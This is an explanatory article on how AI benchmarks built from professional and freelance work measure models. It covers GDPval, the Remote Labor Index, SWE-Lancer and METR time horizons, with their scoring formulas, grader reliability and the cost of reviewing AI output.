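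The newest official figures are for a different test, GDPval v2, a set of long, complex workflows taken from real projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points higher than September's GPT-6 Astra and used 22% fewer output tokens (the units of text a model generates). The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scored 5.3 points higher than its predecessor. GDPval v2 is internal to OpenAI, so nobody outside can rerun it. Its tasks are also different, so the new gains do not extend the series that ended at 74%.

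### What a win saves

GPT-5 produced a deliverable about 90 times faster than a professional and at about 1/474 of the cost. OpenAI cautions that such ratios include only the model's running time and the price of using it, and leave out the people who have to check and correct the work. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore also calculated what happens when an expert tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the job from scratch if it is not good enough:

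expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × professional's time

On the public tasks, professionals took 404 minutes on average to do the work and 109 minutes to review a deliverable. GPT-5 took between four and five minutes, about 90 times faster than the professionals, and had a win rate of 39%. If an expert tries the model once, reviews the output, and does the task themselves when the output isn't good enough, the expected time is about 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times faster than working without the model. If the expert keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, the work is 1.39 times faster.

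| Model | Win rate | Speed-up, model alone | Speed-up, try once | Speed-up, keep trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

Using GPT-4o slowed experts down, because they spent 109 minutes reviewing work that they usually had to redo. According to the formula, trying a model once saves time only if its win rate exceeds the sum of the model's time and the review time, divided by the professional's time. For GPT-5, this threshold is about 28%. A model that improves gradually past the threshold starts to save time without any sudden change in ability.

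Review time also limits the speedup at high win rates. With GPT-5's speed and a win rate of 74%, trying the model once would make the expert about 1.85 times faster. At a win rate of 100%, the expert would be 3.6 times faster, because someone would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each deliverable. Saving more time would then require reviewing faster or skipping review.

The assumptions behind these figures err in both directions. Professionals would probably learn to write better prompts and review faster, as the researchers point out, and in real offices human work is reviewed too. But "keep trying" assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of success. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) had one model attempt each public task twice, and an AI judge reached the same verdict on both attempts for 78% of tasks. A model that fails a task once will therefore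 probably fail it again.

The formula also treats all failures as equal. When OpenAI asked other experts to re-examine a sample of GPT-5's losses, they most often rated the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They rated 29% of the losses bad or catastrophic, including about 3% catastrophic, a category that included wrong diagnoses and recommending fraud. If the sample was typical, roughly 2% of everything GPT-5 produced would have been catastrophic in real use. One such error that a reviewer missed could cost more than many successes saved.

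### Putting a price on each deliverable

GDP and wages determine which occupations GDPval includes but do not affect the score. Every public task counts the same, so each occupation contributes 1/44 of the headline win rate. Concierges and recreation workers, who together number about 350,000, have ten tasks, while the 1.65 million software developers have five. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated a dollar value for each task by multiplying the hours it takes by the occupation's median hourly wage. These values range from $13 to $4,114 in the public set, but the win rate is not weighted by them.

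Zeinali and colleagues use those prices in the score itself. They wanted to know how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of electricity, and for that they needed a dollar figure for each deliverable:

value of a deliverable = hours the expert took × median hourly wage, if the AI wins or ties; otherwise zero

If a task takes a lawyer four hours and the median wage is, say, $70 an hour, a deliverable at least as good as the lawyer's is worth $280 and a slightly worse one is worth nothing. Of the five models tested, all with publicly available weights, the Chinese model GLM 5.2 produced the most value, averaging $74 per task, and cost $1.92 per task to run.

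Ranking occupations by net dollar value per task gives a quite different order from ranking them by win rate. GLM 5.2 had its best win rate on tasks for concierges and recreation workers, where it won or tied 96% of the time, but the net value was only $54 per task. For engineers, it won or tied on 69% of tasks, and the net value was $205. For software developers, the figures were 80% and $186, but that group had only five tasks, so the reported 95% interval for the win rate runs from 40% to 100%. A model that improved only at engineering could raise its dollar figure considerably with a modest change in its win rate.

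To get one figure for a model, the researchers weight each occupation by its sector's share of GDP, divided among the sector's GDPval occupations in proportion to how many people they employ. They avoid wage-bill weights because the price of each deliverable already includes wages, which would then count twice. But each sector's GDP is divided among only the four or five occupations that GDPval sampled from it, so an occupation's weight depends on which others share its sector, and some of the weights are strange. The government sector's social workers, who number about 380,000, have 3.8% of the total weight, while 750,000 lawyers have 1.5%. Concierges and recreation workers together have 3.9%, more than the 3.2% for software developers.

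The price is also the cost of the human labor that the deliverable could replace, which can differ from what a client would pay for it. This cost changes when professionals change how they work. Zeinali and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second set of experts who had used Claude for the same tasks. Those experts spent about 23% less time, and GLM 5.2 matched their work about half as often as it matched the unaided experts' work. GLM 5.2's net value per unit of energy fell by 70%, although its deliverables were the same. Like the task share with current wages, this measure can fall because AI has spread. The researchers kept the unaided experts as their main baseline partly so that the result would not depend on which AI system the experts used.

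### Ranking models against each other

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, built a version of GDPval that needs no human graders. Its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses GDPval's 220 public tasks. Models get a command line and a web browser, and AI judges compare their deliverables in pairs without knowing which model made which. These comparisons determine each model's Elo rating. Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Opus 4.8 led in early June 2026 with 1890, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 1769. By the standard Elo formula, a 121-point gap means judges should prefer Claude's work about two-thirds of the time.

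The first version of GDPval-AA compared models only with other models, so a rating of 1890 did not show whether the work was as good as a professional's. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, on June 15, 2026, Artificial Analysis reset the scale so that human experts' deliverables rated about 1000, replaced its single AI judge with a rotating panel of three, and raised the limit from 100 to 250 steps per task. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, objected that the judges were still AI models and that the human rating was unclear, as Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026) reported. The current version, described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, sets the scale by giving the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a rating of 1600.

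Elo ratings have no maximum, which is useful when models keep improving. But readers cannot compare the 1890 rating from early June with one from late June, because the judges, the zero point and the number of steps all changed at once. Any of these changes could cause an apparent jump between versions.

The rating also does not measure effort. Artificial Analysis (2026) observed that GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per GDPval task at its highest setting, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each took 60. Two models with the same rating could have very different running costs.

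### Complete instructions and tidy files

GDPval gives the model everything it needs in one prompt and accepts one answer. In a real office, working out what the client wants can take longer than writing the document. A lawyer, for example, may have to talk to the client before deciding whether to write a legal brief. GDPval excludes tasks that require proprietary software, personal data, unwritten knowledge or conversation with other people.

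In partial defense of the test, the experts who graded the tasks rated 89% of the public ones "well-specified", meaning that the instructions were about as clear and detailed as instructions at work usually are. OpenAI also tested how much models depend on clear instructions by cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find a figure in the reference files and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The experiment used an earlier version of the public set, so its win rates are not comparable with the main results, but it is the cleanest evidence on this question because little except the instructions changed.

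APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, includes some of the disorder of real work that GDPval leaves out. Investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers created its 480 tasks, which take a professional about two hours on average. The model works in a simulated file system with duplicate files, half-finished projects and documents about unrelated clients. In one task, the model must decide whether the data exposed in a breach count as personal data under European privacy law, using a folder that also holds another client's files and privacy laws from other jurisdictions. About 90% of the answers are text. An AI judge checks each answer against a rubric, which lists the facts that a correct answer should contain.

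In February 2026, the top score on APEX-Agents was 30%, by Claude Opus 4.6, while GPT-5.2 Pro had 74% on GDPval. The two tests are scored differently, so the gap does not measure the effect of untidy files. APEX-Agents uses a rubric to check work against fixed answers, while GDPval's win-or-tie rate depends on how good the human competitor was. Mercor's reviewers also used language models to make the APEX-Agents tasks harder, which may have made them less typical of real work. Brand and Burnham suspect that APEX-Agents understates what models can do, because it makes them manage 79 specialized tools when they would probably work better by writing code.

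SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, released GDPx on November 2, 2026. The firm regards GDPval as a test from before modern AI agents, because every detail is in the prompt. GDPx has long assignments in eleven fields, with a default limit of eight hours. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a finance task set in a mock private equity deal, where the model has to find the facts in about 2,000 files. Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score on GDPx, 12%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 9.6%, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. Every model scored zero on the legal tasks, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance.

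These results are good evidence that models that match professionals on GDPval can fail badly on longer work that requires finding things out, but weaker evidence about how much paid work is beyond AI. SemiAnalysis chose fields where it expects early AI revenue to concentrate and left out government, real estate and insurance. Safety filters, which block some requests on topics such as cybersecurity and biology, also lowered the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Without the three fields where the filters mattered, GPT-6 Astra would have come first.

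### How reliable are the graders?

OpenAI trained an automated grader, built on GPT-5, to predict which deliverable a human expert would prefer. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while human experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. OpenAI scores each verdict as 1 for an AI win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and counts agreement as one minus the difference between two verdicts. Two graders who picked winners by coin toss would reach 50% on this measure. Human experts therefore beat chance by 21 points, while the automated grader beat it by 16, so describing the grader as "within 5%" of human agreement understates the shortfall.

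The automated grader was also less reliable when grading work by strong OpenAI models, possibly because language models tend to favor writing like their own. OpenAI recommends human graders and does not substitute the automated one for them. Zeinali and colleagues relied on an AI judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It agreed with two other AI judges on the exact verdict 74% and 77% of the time. On whether the AI had lost, it agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons (72%), a sample too small to show whether the judge favors particular kinds of work.

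The 71% agreement rate among experts partly reflects differences of taste, since graders considered style and appearance as well as correctness. They may give appearance too much weight. Claude Opus 4.1 won on 48% of PowerPoint tasks and 46% of PDF tasks, but on a much lower share of plain-text tasks. The Decoder suggests that neat layout sways graders even when the content is no better. Brand and Burnham have a similar concern, because little is known about how graders are encouraged to think like a paying customer. GPT-5's five-point gain from better formatting fits this explanation, though a client might reasonably prefer a report without formatting faults such as black squares.

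Random disagreement between graders also narrows the range of scores. If graders picked the wrong winner in a fifth of comparisons, a model whose work was always better than the professional's would score 80%, and one whose work was always worse would score 20%. An error rate of this size is plausible, because the experts who reviewed GPT-5's losses a second time thought GPT-5 had produced the better deliverable in 23% of them. Large differences in quality should be easier to see, however. Graders agreed most about the weakest models, and they might also agree about a model far better than any professional.

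### When the professional is no longer a challenge

A score of 74% on GDPval leaves at most 26 points to gain, and perhaps fewer if graders make random errors. On some tasks, the professional's version may also be about as good as a quote or a form letter can be, which leaves no room for a clear win. At the 2024–25 pace of 21 points a year, 26 points is little more than one year of progress, so GDPval has the same ceiling problem as Mertens and colleagues' success rates. MMLU, a set of exam questions, had this problem too. Most models did poorly on it in 2020, but by late 2024 several were close to a perfect score, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*.

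Patwardhan and colleagues anticipated this and claim that GDPval has no upper limit, since testers can replace the professional's work with a stronger model's and keep comparing. Artificial Analysis has in effect done so with its Elo ratings. Experts working with AI, as in Zeinali and colleagues' study, could also serve as the baseline, and would remain a meaningful standard for as long as clients could hire them. With either baseline, new scores would not be comparable with earlier ones unless someone tested the old and new baselines against each other. For example, a 50% win rate against the previous year's best model describes a different level of ability each year.

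The age of the GDPval tasks causes further problems because more than half depend on research on the live web. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of tasks now assume a date in the past, such as one that asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025. A model that attempts such a task later can look up what happened, so hindsight could account for a few points of any future rise in scores. Two tasks also pointed to web pages that no longer worked.

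### What a high score would imply

Brand and Burnham reviewed GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on freelance projects that clients had paid for. They expect progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness. They conclude that a near-perfect score would mean AI could carry out isolated, well-described tasks in a wide range of professions. Workers would then spend less time producing documents and more time planning, delegating and checking, a change they compare to the effect of coding agents on programmers. A near-perfect score would not mean that AI could do a professional's whole job, because the tests leave out a company's policies and strategy and the conversations in which people work out what they want.

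They compare GDPval to SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix bugs in real software. That test covers a narrow part of a programmer's work, and a high score never meant that a company could do without programmers. Likewise, GDPval's 74% is a success rate on 220 chosen assignments and doesn't measure the share of paid work that AI can do. OpenAI's own cost analysis supports their emphasis on checking, because review takes up a growing share of the expert's time as the model's win rate rises.

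Brand and Burnham judged the tests as they stood in February 2026, and AI may master some of the parts of office work that the tests leave out sooner than others. Searching through thousands of files is closer to what current agents do than negotiating with a client. To measure that progress, Brand and Burnham want tests with complete assignments in the messy context of real work. They consider the Remote Labor Index more realistic than GDPval because the index's projects came from actual clients.

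## Tests built from paid freelance projects

GDPval's dollar values are estimates from hours and wages, and no client agreed to pay them. The estimate for a logo would be the same even if nobody wanted the logo. A price that someone has paid carries more information. If a shop owner pays a freelancer $300 for a logo, the owner thinks it is worth at least $300, and the freelancer is willing to make it for that much.

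Real prices also depend on things other than the work. The same logo can sell for more if the client is in a hurry, and for less if the freelancer has no reviews or lives in a low-wage country. Paid projects are still useful for testing AI because somebody wanted each one enough to buy it.

### SWE-Lancer

In February 2025 OpenAI released SWE-Lancer, a test that scores models by the total price of the jobs they get right. It uses about 1,400 software jobs, worth $1 million in total, from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work. The jobs range from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 feature, according to The Decoder. In some the model writes code, and in others it acts as a manager and chooses between solutions that human developers proposed. Experienced developers wrote tests that imitate a user. To check a fix for a bug in profile pictures, for example, the tests log in, upload pictures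 and interact with another account.

The best model at launch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded on 26.2% of the coding jobs and 44.9% of the management decisions. On the public half of the test, it earned $208,050 out of $500,800, or 42%. This share is well above its success rate on coding, so management decisions probably earned it much of the money. Weighting by price makes the $32,000 feature count as much as 640 small bug fixes.

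A year later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) reported a score of 81.4% on the public coding jobs, up from 74.6% for GPT-5.2. The announcement gives no dollar figure, so the jobs the model failed could be mostly cheap fixes or mostly expensive features. Like GDPval, the test has little room left to show progress.

*Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025) imitates SWE-Lancer with more than 1,100 programming tasks with estimated prices. It reports an average price of about $306 and a total of roughly $1.6 million, but 1,100 tasks at $306 each would total only about $340,000. This discrepancy matters because the test reports its results in dollars.

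### What the Remote Labor Index contains

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, launched the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to cover freelance work beyond coding. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 240 projects in 23 fields. Each has a written brief, any files needed for the work, and the deliverable that a professional produced. One project, a 3D model and five short animations of a new set of earbuds, took the freelancer 60 hours. In another, a musician spent about 30 hours arranging "Singing in the Rain" for a particular list of instruments.

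The projects took 28.9 hours and cost $633 on average, with medians of 11.5 hours and $200. In total, they took over 6,000 hours and cost about $144,000. Brand and Burnham point out that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more than the average project. A week of animation and a short legal memo can therefore have similar prices, although they may be very different tests of an AI system.

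Some of the prices in the index are expert estimates. The professionals reported prices from memory or records, giving either what they had earned or what they thought would be a fair price for redoing the work. Price and hours have a correlation of 0.785 on logarithmic scales. Brand and Burnham take this as a sign that the hours are fairly realistic, though the same person usually supplied both numbers.

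The average project works out to about $22 an hour. The 358 freelancers the researchers recruited had earned an average of $23,364 on Upwork over 2,341 hours, or about $10 an hour. The project rate may be higher because the freelancers offered their better-paid work, or because some of the reported prices are too high or the hours too low.

### What a reasonable client would accept

Three people compare each AI deliverable with the professional's and decide by majority whether it satisfies the brief as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it. If the professional's version has small flaws, the judges allow the AI similar ones. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass.

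Judges took 11.4 minutes on average, far less than the hour or more that graders spent on a GDPval comparison. The early failures were easy to spot, such as an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. In about 400 evaluations, judges marked 46% of the deliverables as poor quality, 36% as incomplete and 18% as corrupt or otherwise unusable. Some deliverables fell into more than one group.

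The judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval's experts. But almost every deliverable failed, and two judges who each accepted a random 3% of deliverables would agree about 94% of the time. The audits are better evidence that the judgments were accurate. The researchers checked every deliverable that had passed. Two researchers also rejudged 50 randomly chosen projects and found none that the judges had wrongly failed. However, a sample of 50 cannot rule out a wrongful rejection rate of up to 5.8%, more than twice the best score at launch.

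Mazeika and colleagues expect judges to agree less often as AI's work improves, because finding its faults will take more time and expertise. The index will then record more successes, but the judgments behind them will be less certain.

### Four scores for the same work

Mazeika and colleagues also calculated an Elo rating and two measures in money. The first agents rank differently depending on the measure:

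| Agent | Automation rate | Projects passed | Dollars earned | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 | $1,720 | 509 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 5 | $1,280 | 441 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 5 | $858 | 468 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4 | $1,180 | 436 |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 3 | $520 | 454 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 2 | $210 | 411 |

The automation rate gives every project the same weight. It also gives no credit for partial success, so an agent whose floor plans improved from useless to nearly acceptable would score zero both times. Elo can reflect this improvement because judges compare two AI deliverables and decide which is closer to what a client would accept. The professionals' rating is fixed at 1000, and a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one in favor of the higher-rated side. Manus's rating of 509 implies that it matched professionals about 6% of the time, but it did so 2.5% of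 the time. Elo was therefore better for ranking these agents than for estimating how much work they could do.

*Dollars earned* is the total price of the projects an agent completed, out of a possible $143,991. Manus passed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the money, because the jobs it could do were cheaper than average. GPT-5 earned more than Grok 4 with one fewer completed project. The measure is sensitive to a few large projects. The most expensive one cost $22,500, nearly 16% of the total. An agent that completed only that project would have an automation rate of 0.4% but would earn 13 times as much as Manus. About 5% of projects have no price, and completing them earns nothing.

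The fourth measure, *autoflation*, is the fall in the cost of the whole bundle of projects if clients use whichever acceptable option is cheapest, human or AI:

autoflation = 1 − (total cost using the cheapest acceptable option for each project) / (total cost using professionals)

Suppose the bundle had three projects, priced at $100, $300 and $600, and an AI agent could do the first two for $5 each but failed the third. The bundle would cost $610 instead of $1,000, so autoflation would be 39%. The method resembles a consumer price index, which tracks the price of a fixed basket of goods.

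Autoflation combines the results of all the agents tested, so adding another agent can never lower it. Even an agent no better than the others would probably raise it by completing a few projects they had not. At launch, an AI attempt cost $2.34 on average, so cheaper models could hardly have raised autoflation. Higher spending per attempt could lower it, since an agent that spent $120 on a $100 project would save the client nothing. The calculation also leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of checking which deliverables are acceptable.

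Scale AI's public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, describes a related measure called cost savings. It averages the percentage saved on each project, so a $200 project counts as much as the $22,500 one.

### From 2.5% to 15.8%

Scores rose slowly at first and then quickly. The next table gives the main steps, with the number of successes implied by each rate:

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects passed | Agent software and budget |
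|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 | Manus's own |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 | Upgraded test setup |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 | Claude Cowork |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 | Codex CLI, $50 a project |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 | Claude Code, $50 a project |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | Claude Code, $150 a project |

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported a slightly higher initial score of 16.1% for Fable 5 and explained that the US government had restricted access to the model after the evaluators had tested it on only 218 projects. If Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects, it would have scored 14.6%. The later figure of 15.8% corresponds to 38 successes out of 240, so it probably covers the full set. Fable 5 was still first on the leaderboard in late July 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus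 5.5.

Scale AI gives no confidence intervals. If the 240 projects were a random sample of similar work, Fable 5's 38 successes would be consistent with a true success rate of about 12% to 21%, and Opus 4.8's 20 successes with about 6% to 12%. Fable 5's lead is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain. The launch agents were one or two projects apart, so their order is very weak evidence of which was better.

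The test conditions changed along with the models. The first agents had an hour per project and a limit of $30, on computers with little of the relevant software. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes a newer setup in which agents have up to 24 hours, a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a powerful graphics chip when they need one. A second AI agent acts as a demanding client, reviewing the work and returning it for revision until it is satisfied or the money runs out.

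The choice of software alone can change a model's score substantially. At launch, GPT-5 completed four projects when it worked through a command line and two when it operated a graphical desktop. Opus 4.8 scored 8.33%, up from Opus 4.6's 4.17%, but it also used a new setup. The leaderboard lists no run of Opus 4.6 in that setup, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the model.

The last doubling is a cleaner comparison, because Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 used the same agent software, time limit and applications. Apart from the model, only the budget limit differed, at $50 for Opus 4.8 and $150 for Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety raised the limit so that most projects could finish, and Fable 5 costs more per token, so the extra money did not buy three times as much work. Fable 5's improvement probably comes mostly from the model. But the Center also found that the critic agent helps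 turn extra spending into better deliverables, and it has not yet studied the effect of cost in detail. Running Opus 4.8 with $150, or Fable 5 with $50, would show how much the budget contributed.

A client who wants a finished product has less reason to separate the model from its software, since the client buys both, but does care about the cost. If every Fable 5 attempt had used its full $150, each success would have cost about $950 in attempts, more than the average professional charged. Most attempts used less, so the actual cost was lower. Still, a system could get better at freelance work without becoming a cheaper way to get it done, and labor replacement requires both.

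Even Fable 5 often falls short in ways that a client would notice. One brief was for an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5's version is much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone look carelessly made. The Center shows three sample projects, and judges would not have accepted Fable 5's work on any of them.

### The judge that overestimated new models

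Because human judging is slow, the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens both deliverables in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The Center set the judge's pass mark so that it would accept about as many deliverables from four earlier agents as the human judges had, which was 3.3%. When the judge graded two newer models with the same pass mark, it was far too generous:

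| Model | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge's scores showed the rate rising from about 3% to about 18% in a single generation of models, while the human judges' scores showed it roughly doubling. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it might be useful for choosing between them, but its errors were large enough to greatly exaggerate the improvement.

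GPT-5.5's bathroom design shows how a judge can go wrong. The project required a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. A judge has to open the model in design software to notice the difference, and AI agents are still poor at using such software. The calibration also relied on only about 32 successes by weaker models, whose failures may have been more obvious.

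### Longer projects were not harder

The Center also grouped the projects by how long the professionals had taken to complete them. Success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the human time increased. For example, AI agents fail at transcribing music and testing a real-time game, which skilled people can do quickly, but finish in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours. Time horizons measure a model by the length of human task it can complete, which assumes that success rates fall as tasks take people longer. The Center found that time horizons fit this index badly.

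The result is uncertain. GPT-5.5 passed 15 projects and Fable 5 passed 38, so splitting them into several groups leaves few successes in each. The professionals reported their own hours, and 16% of the projects have no hours reported. A trend could also appear once models complete more of the projects.

If the result holds, it also weakens the case for scoring in dollars. Price closely tracks human hours in this index, and hours do not predict which projects AI will fail, so a $5,000 project may be no harder for AI than a $200 one. Dollars earned would still show how much paid work an agent could take over, but an agent could earn a lot by completing one long project that happened to suit it.

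### A sample of one market

The index includes 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires physical labor, a team or conversations with the client, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also dropped most legal categories to protect personal information. Judges had to be able to view every deliverable in a web browser, which ruled out desktop applications.

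The remaining work is mostly work that a judge can look at or listen to. Video, 3D modeling, graphic design, games, audio and architecture are among the largest categories. Language models are weaker in these areas than in writing. Agents were also held back by having to use less capable substitutes for Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360, which do not run on Linux, as Brand and Burnham note.

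The test also excluded content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects. That makes sense for a test that needs to distinguish between models, but it makes the score lower as an estimate of the share of remote work AI can do. If writing made up a tenth of the market and AI could do half of it, for example, including it would have raised the launch score from 2.5% to about 7%. Excluding work with clients and teams probably raises the score, since most of it would be hard for an agent working alone.

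Mazeika and colleagues argue that their sample is much closer to real freelance work than earlier tests are. They compare project types by counting the category names on Upwork, which gives small categories as much weight as large ones. Counting individual jobs would, as they acknowledge, give more weight to software, which is one of AI's strongest areas. Their comparison of completion times is better because it uses 275 actual jobs by 60 randomly chosen freelancers.

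The index therefore samples self-contained, mostly visual and audio projects that people buy on one platform. Like GDPval's win-or-tie rate, Fable 5's 15.8% is the model's success rate on chosen assignments, not the share of remote labor it could replace.

The freelance market is also changing, which makes the sample less representative. Most of the projects with known dates are less than five years old, and the researchers did not adjust their prices for inflation. Fixed prices keep the total of $143,991 comparable across models, but a buyer may now pay a different amount for the same work. Upwork (2026) reported that contracts for generative AI and creative production grew 90% in a year while earnings per contract fell 13%. Earnings from more complex work with AI rose 45%. Upwork has an interest in showing that freelancers who use AI do well, and some of the change may reflect a different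 mix of projects. If prices are shifting this way, though, the old ones are a poor guide to current prices.

Clients are also asking for different things. In November 2026, OpenAI's study with Upwork, *Work at the Frontier*, reported changes in demand for freelance services, new combinations of skills in project descriptions, and larger budgets for AI-related work. The index, like a task list fixed in one year, gives no weight to such new work.

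Mazeika and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable AI to keep up as jobs change. The electronic calculator replaced people who did arithmetic for a living, but it could not do the new jobs they moved to. An AI that could do all current remote work, provided its developers had not simply tuned it to the test, would probably have general skills that carried over to new jobs. This is plausible for a system that scores near 100% on a broad enough set of projects, but much less certain for one at 15.8%, whose successes could come from a few kinds of work that suit it. Breaking the score down by field, as well as by price, would help show whether they do.

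## Replacing human labor as the unit

Replacing labor means that AI does the work in place of a person, at lower cost. Fable 5's 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index measures only quality. A client who would accept an AI agent's animation may still hire a freelancer, because the agent costs more or because nobody at the company can tell whether its work is sound.

If a translator who charges $400 for a product manual has AI write a first draft and finishes in half the time, AI has assisted her, but she still does the job. If an AI system's translation is as good as hers but costs $600 to produce, the customer has no reason to switch. If it costs $5 but gets the wiring instructions wrong, it doesn't replace her either. But replacement doesn't require equal quality. A customer who only wants the gist may prefer a clumsy $5 translation to a good one for $400, even though GDPval's graders would score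 the clumsy one as a loss.

Someone also has to find out whether the quality is acceptable, which costs money. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, separate the cost of automating a task from the cost of verifying the result. In a simple form, replacement pays when:

AI's cost + cost of checking + expected cost of missed errors < cost of the person's work

They expect the cost of automating tasks to fall much faster than the cost of checking the results, so AI could cheaply do more and more tasks that nobody could afford to check. They don't test this theoretical model, but it fits the early popularity of chat, images and short pieces of code, which users can check in seconds. On GDPval, by contrast, experts took about a quarter as long to review work as to do it.

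AI that only assists workers can also lead to layoffs. If ten translators using AI can do the work that twenty did before, an agency can lay off ten, even though AI never translated a manual on its own. But if lower prices double orders, the agency keeps all twenty. Job counts therefore don't show whether AI is replacing workers or assisting them.

### Watt's horse

Engineers have used replaced labor as a unit before. In the 1780s James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton charged mine owners a share of the money their steam engine saved on coal. Mills and breweries that ran on horses had no coal bill to reduce, so Watt told their owners how many horses an engine would replace. He estimated that a horse turning a mill did about 33,000 foot-pounds of work a minute, enough to lift 33,000 pounds by one foot, and that figure became one horsepower.

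Horsepower worked as a unit because the horses did only one kind of work, turning a shaft. An engine that turned it as hard and as fast did everything the miller wanted from the horses. Watt also set a standard value for one horse's power, so an engine's rating didn't depend on whose horses a customer owned. Horsepower can also be added, so two ten-horsepower engines do the work of twenty horses.

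General work, unlike the work of a horse, has no single physical output to measure. An AI system that does the work of 30 translators and no plumbers can't be rated in "people" until someone decides how many translators equal a plumber, and that choice brings back the wage weights used in the task share. A standard person is also hard to define, because people can work faster with the AI being measured, as the experts using Claude did in Zeinali and colleagues' study. Watt didn't have this problem, because steam engines did not make horses stronger. Researchers could fix the standard as he did, for instance as a professional working without AI, but fewer and fewer such people will be available to test.

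### Hours of human work

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, avoids the problem of dealing with many kinds of work by testing mostly software tasks, and it measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes skilled humans. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It does not measure how long the AI takes, which is usually several times less.

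METR first hires engineers to do each task. Usually about four people try it, and the task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the 228 tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, METR had no valid timings and relied on an expert's value. The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes. The curve can be written:

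log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the human time. A better model has a higher α, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the time at which the right-hand side equals zero.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) estimates that the 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% horizon. On METR's curve, this means that each doubling of task length halves the odds of success. A model with a 50% horizon of eight hours would then succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks, 67% of four-hour tasks and 33% of sixteen-hour tasks.

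Success rates vary widely between the tasks behind these averages. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who could identify the tasks on which it always succeeds could hand those over completely.

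The horizon has grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). But METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. The horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time, so estimating it requires many tasks that the model fails, and the longest tasks take a person only about 30 hours. Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest tasks, so its 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

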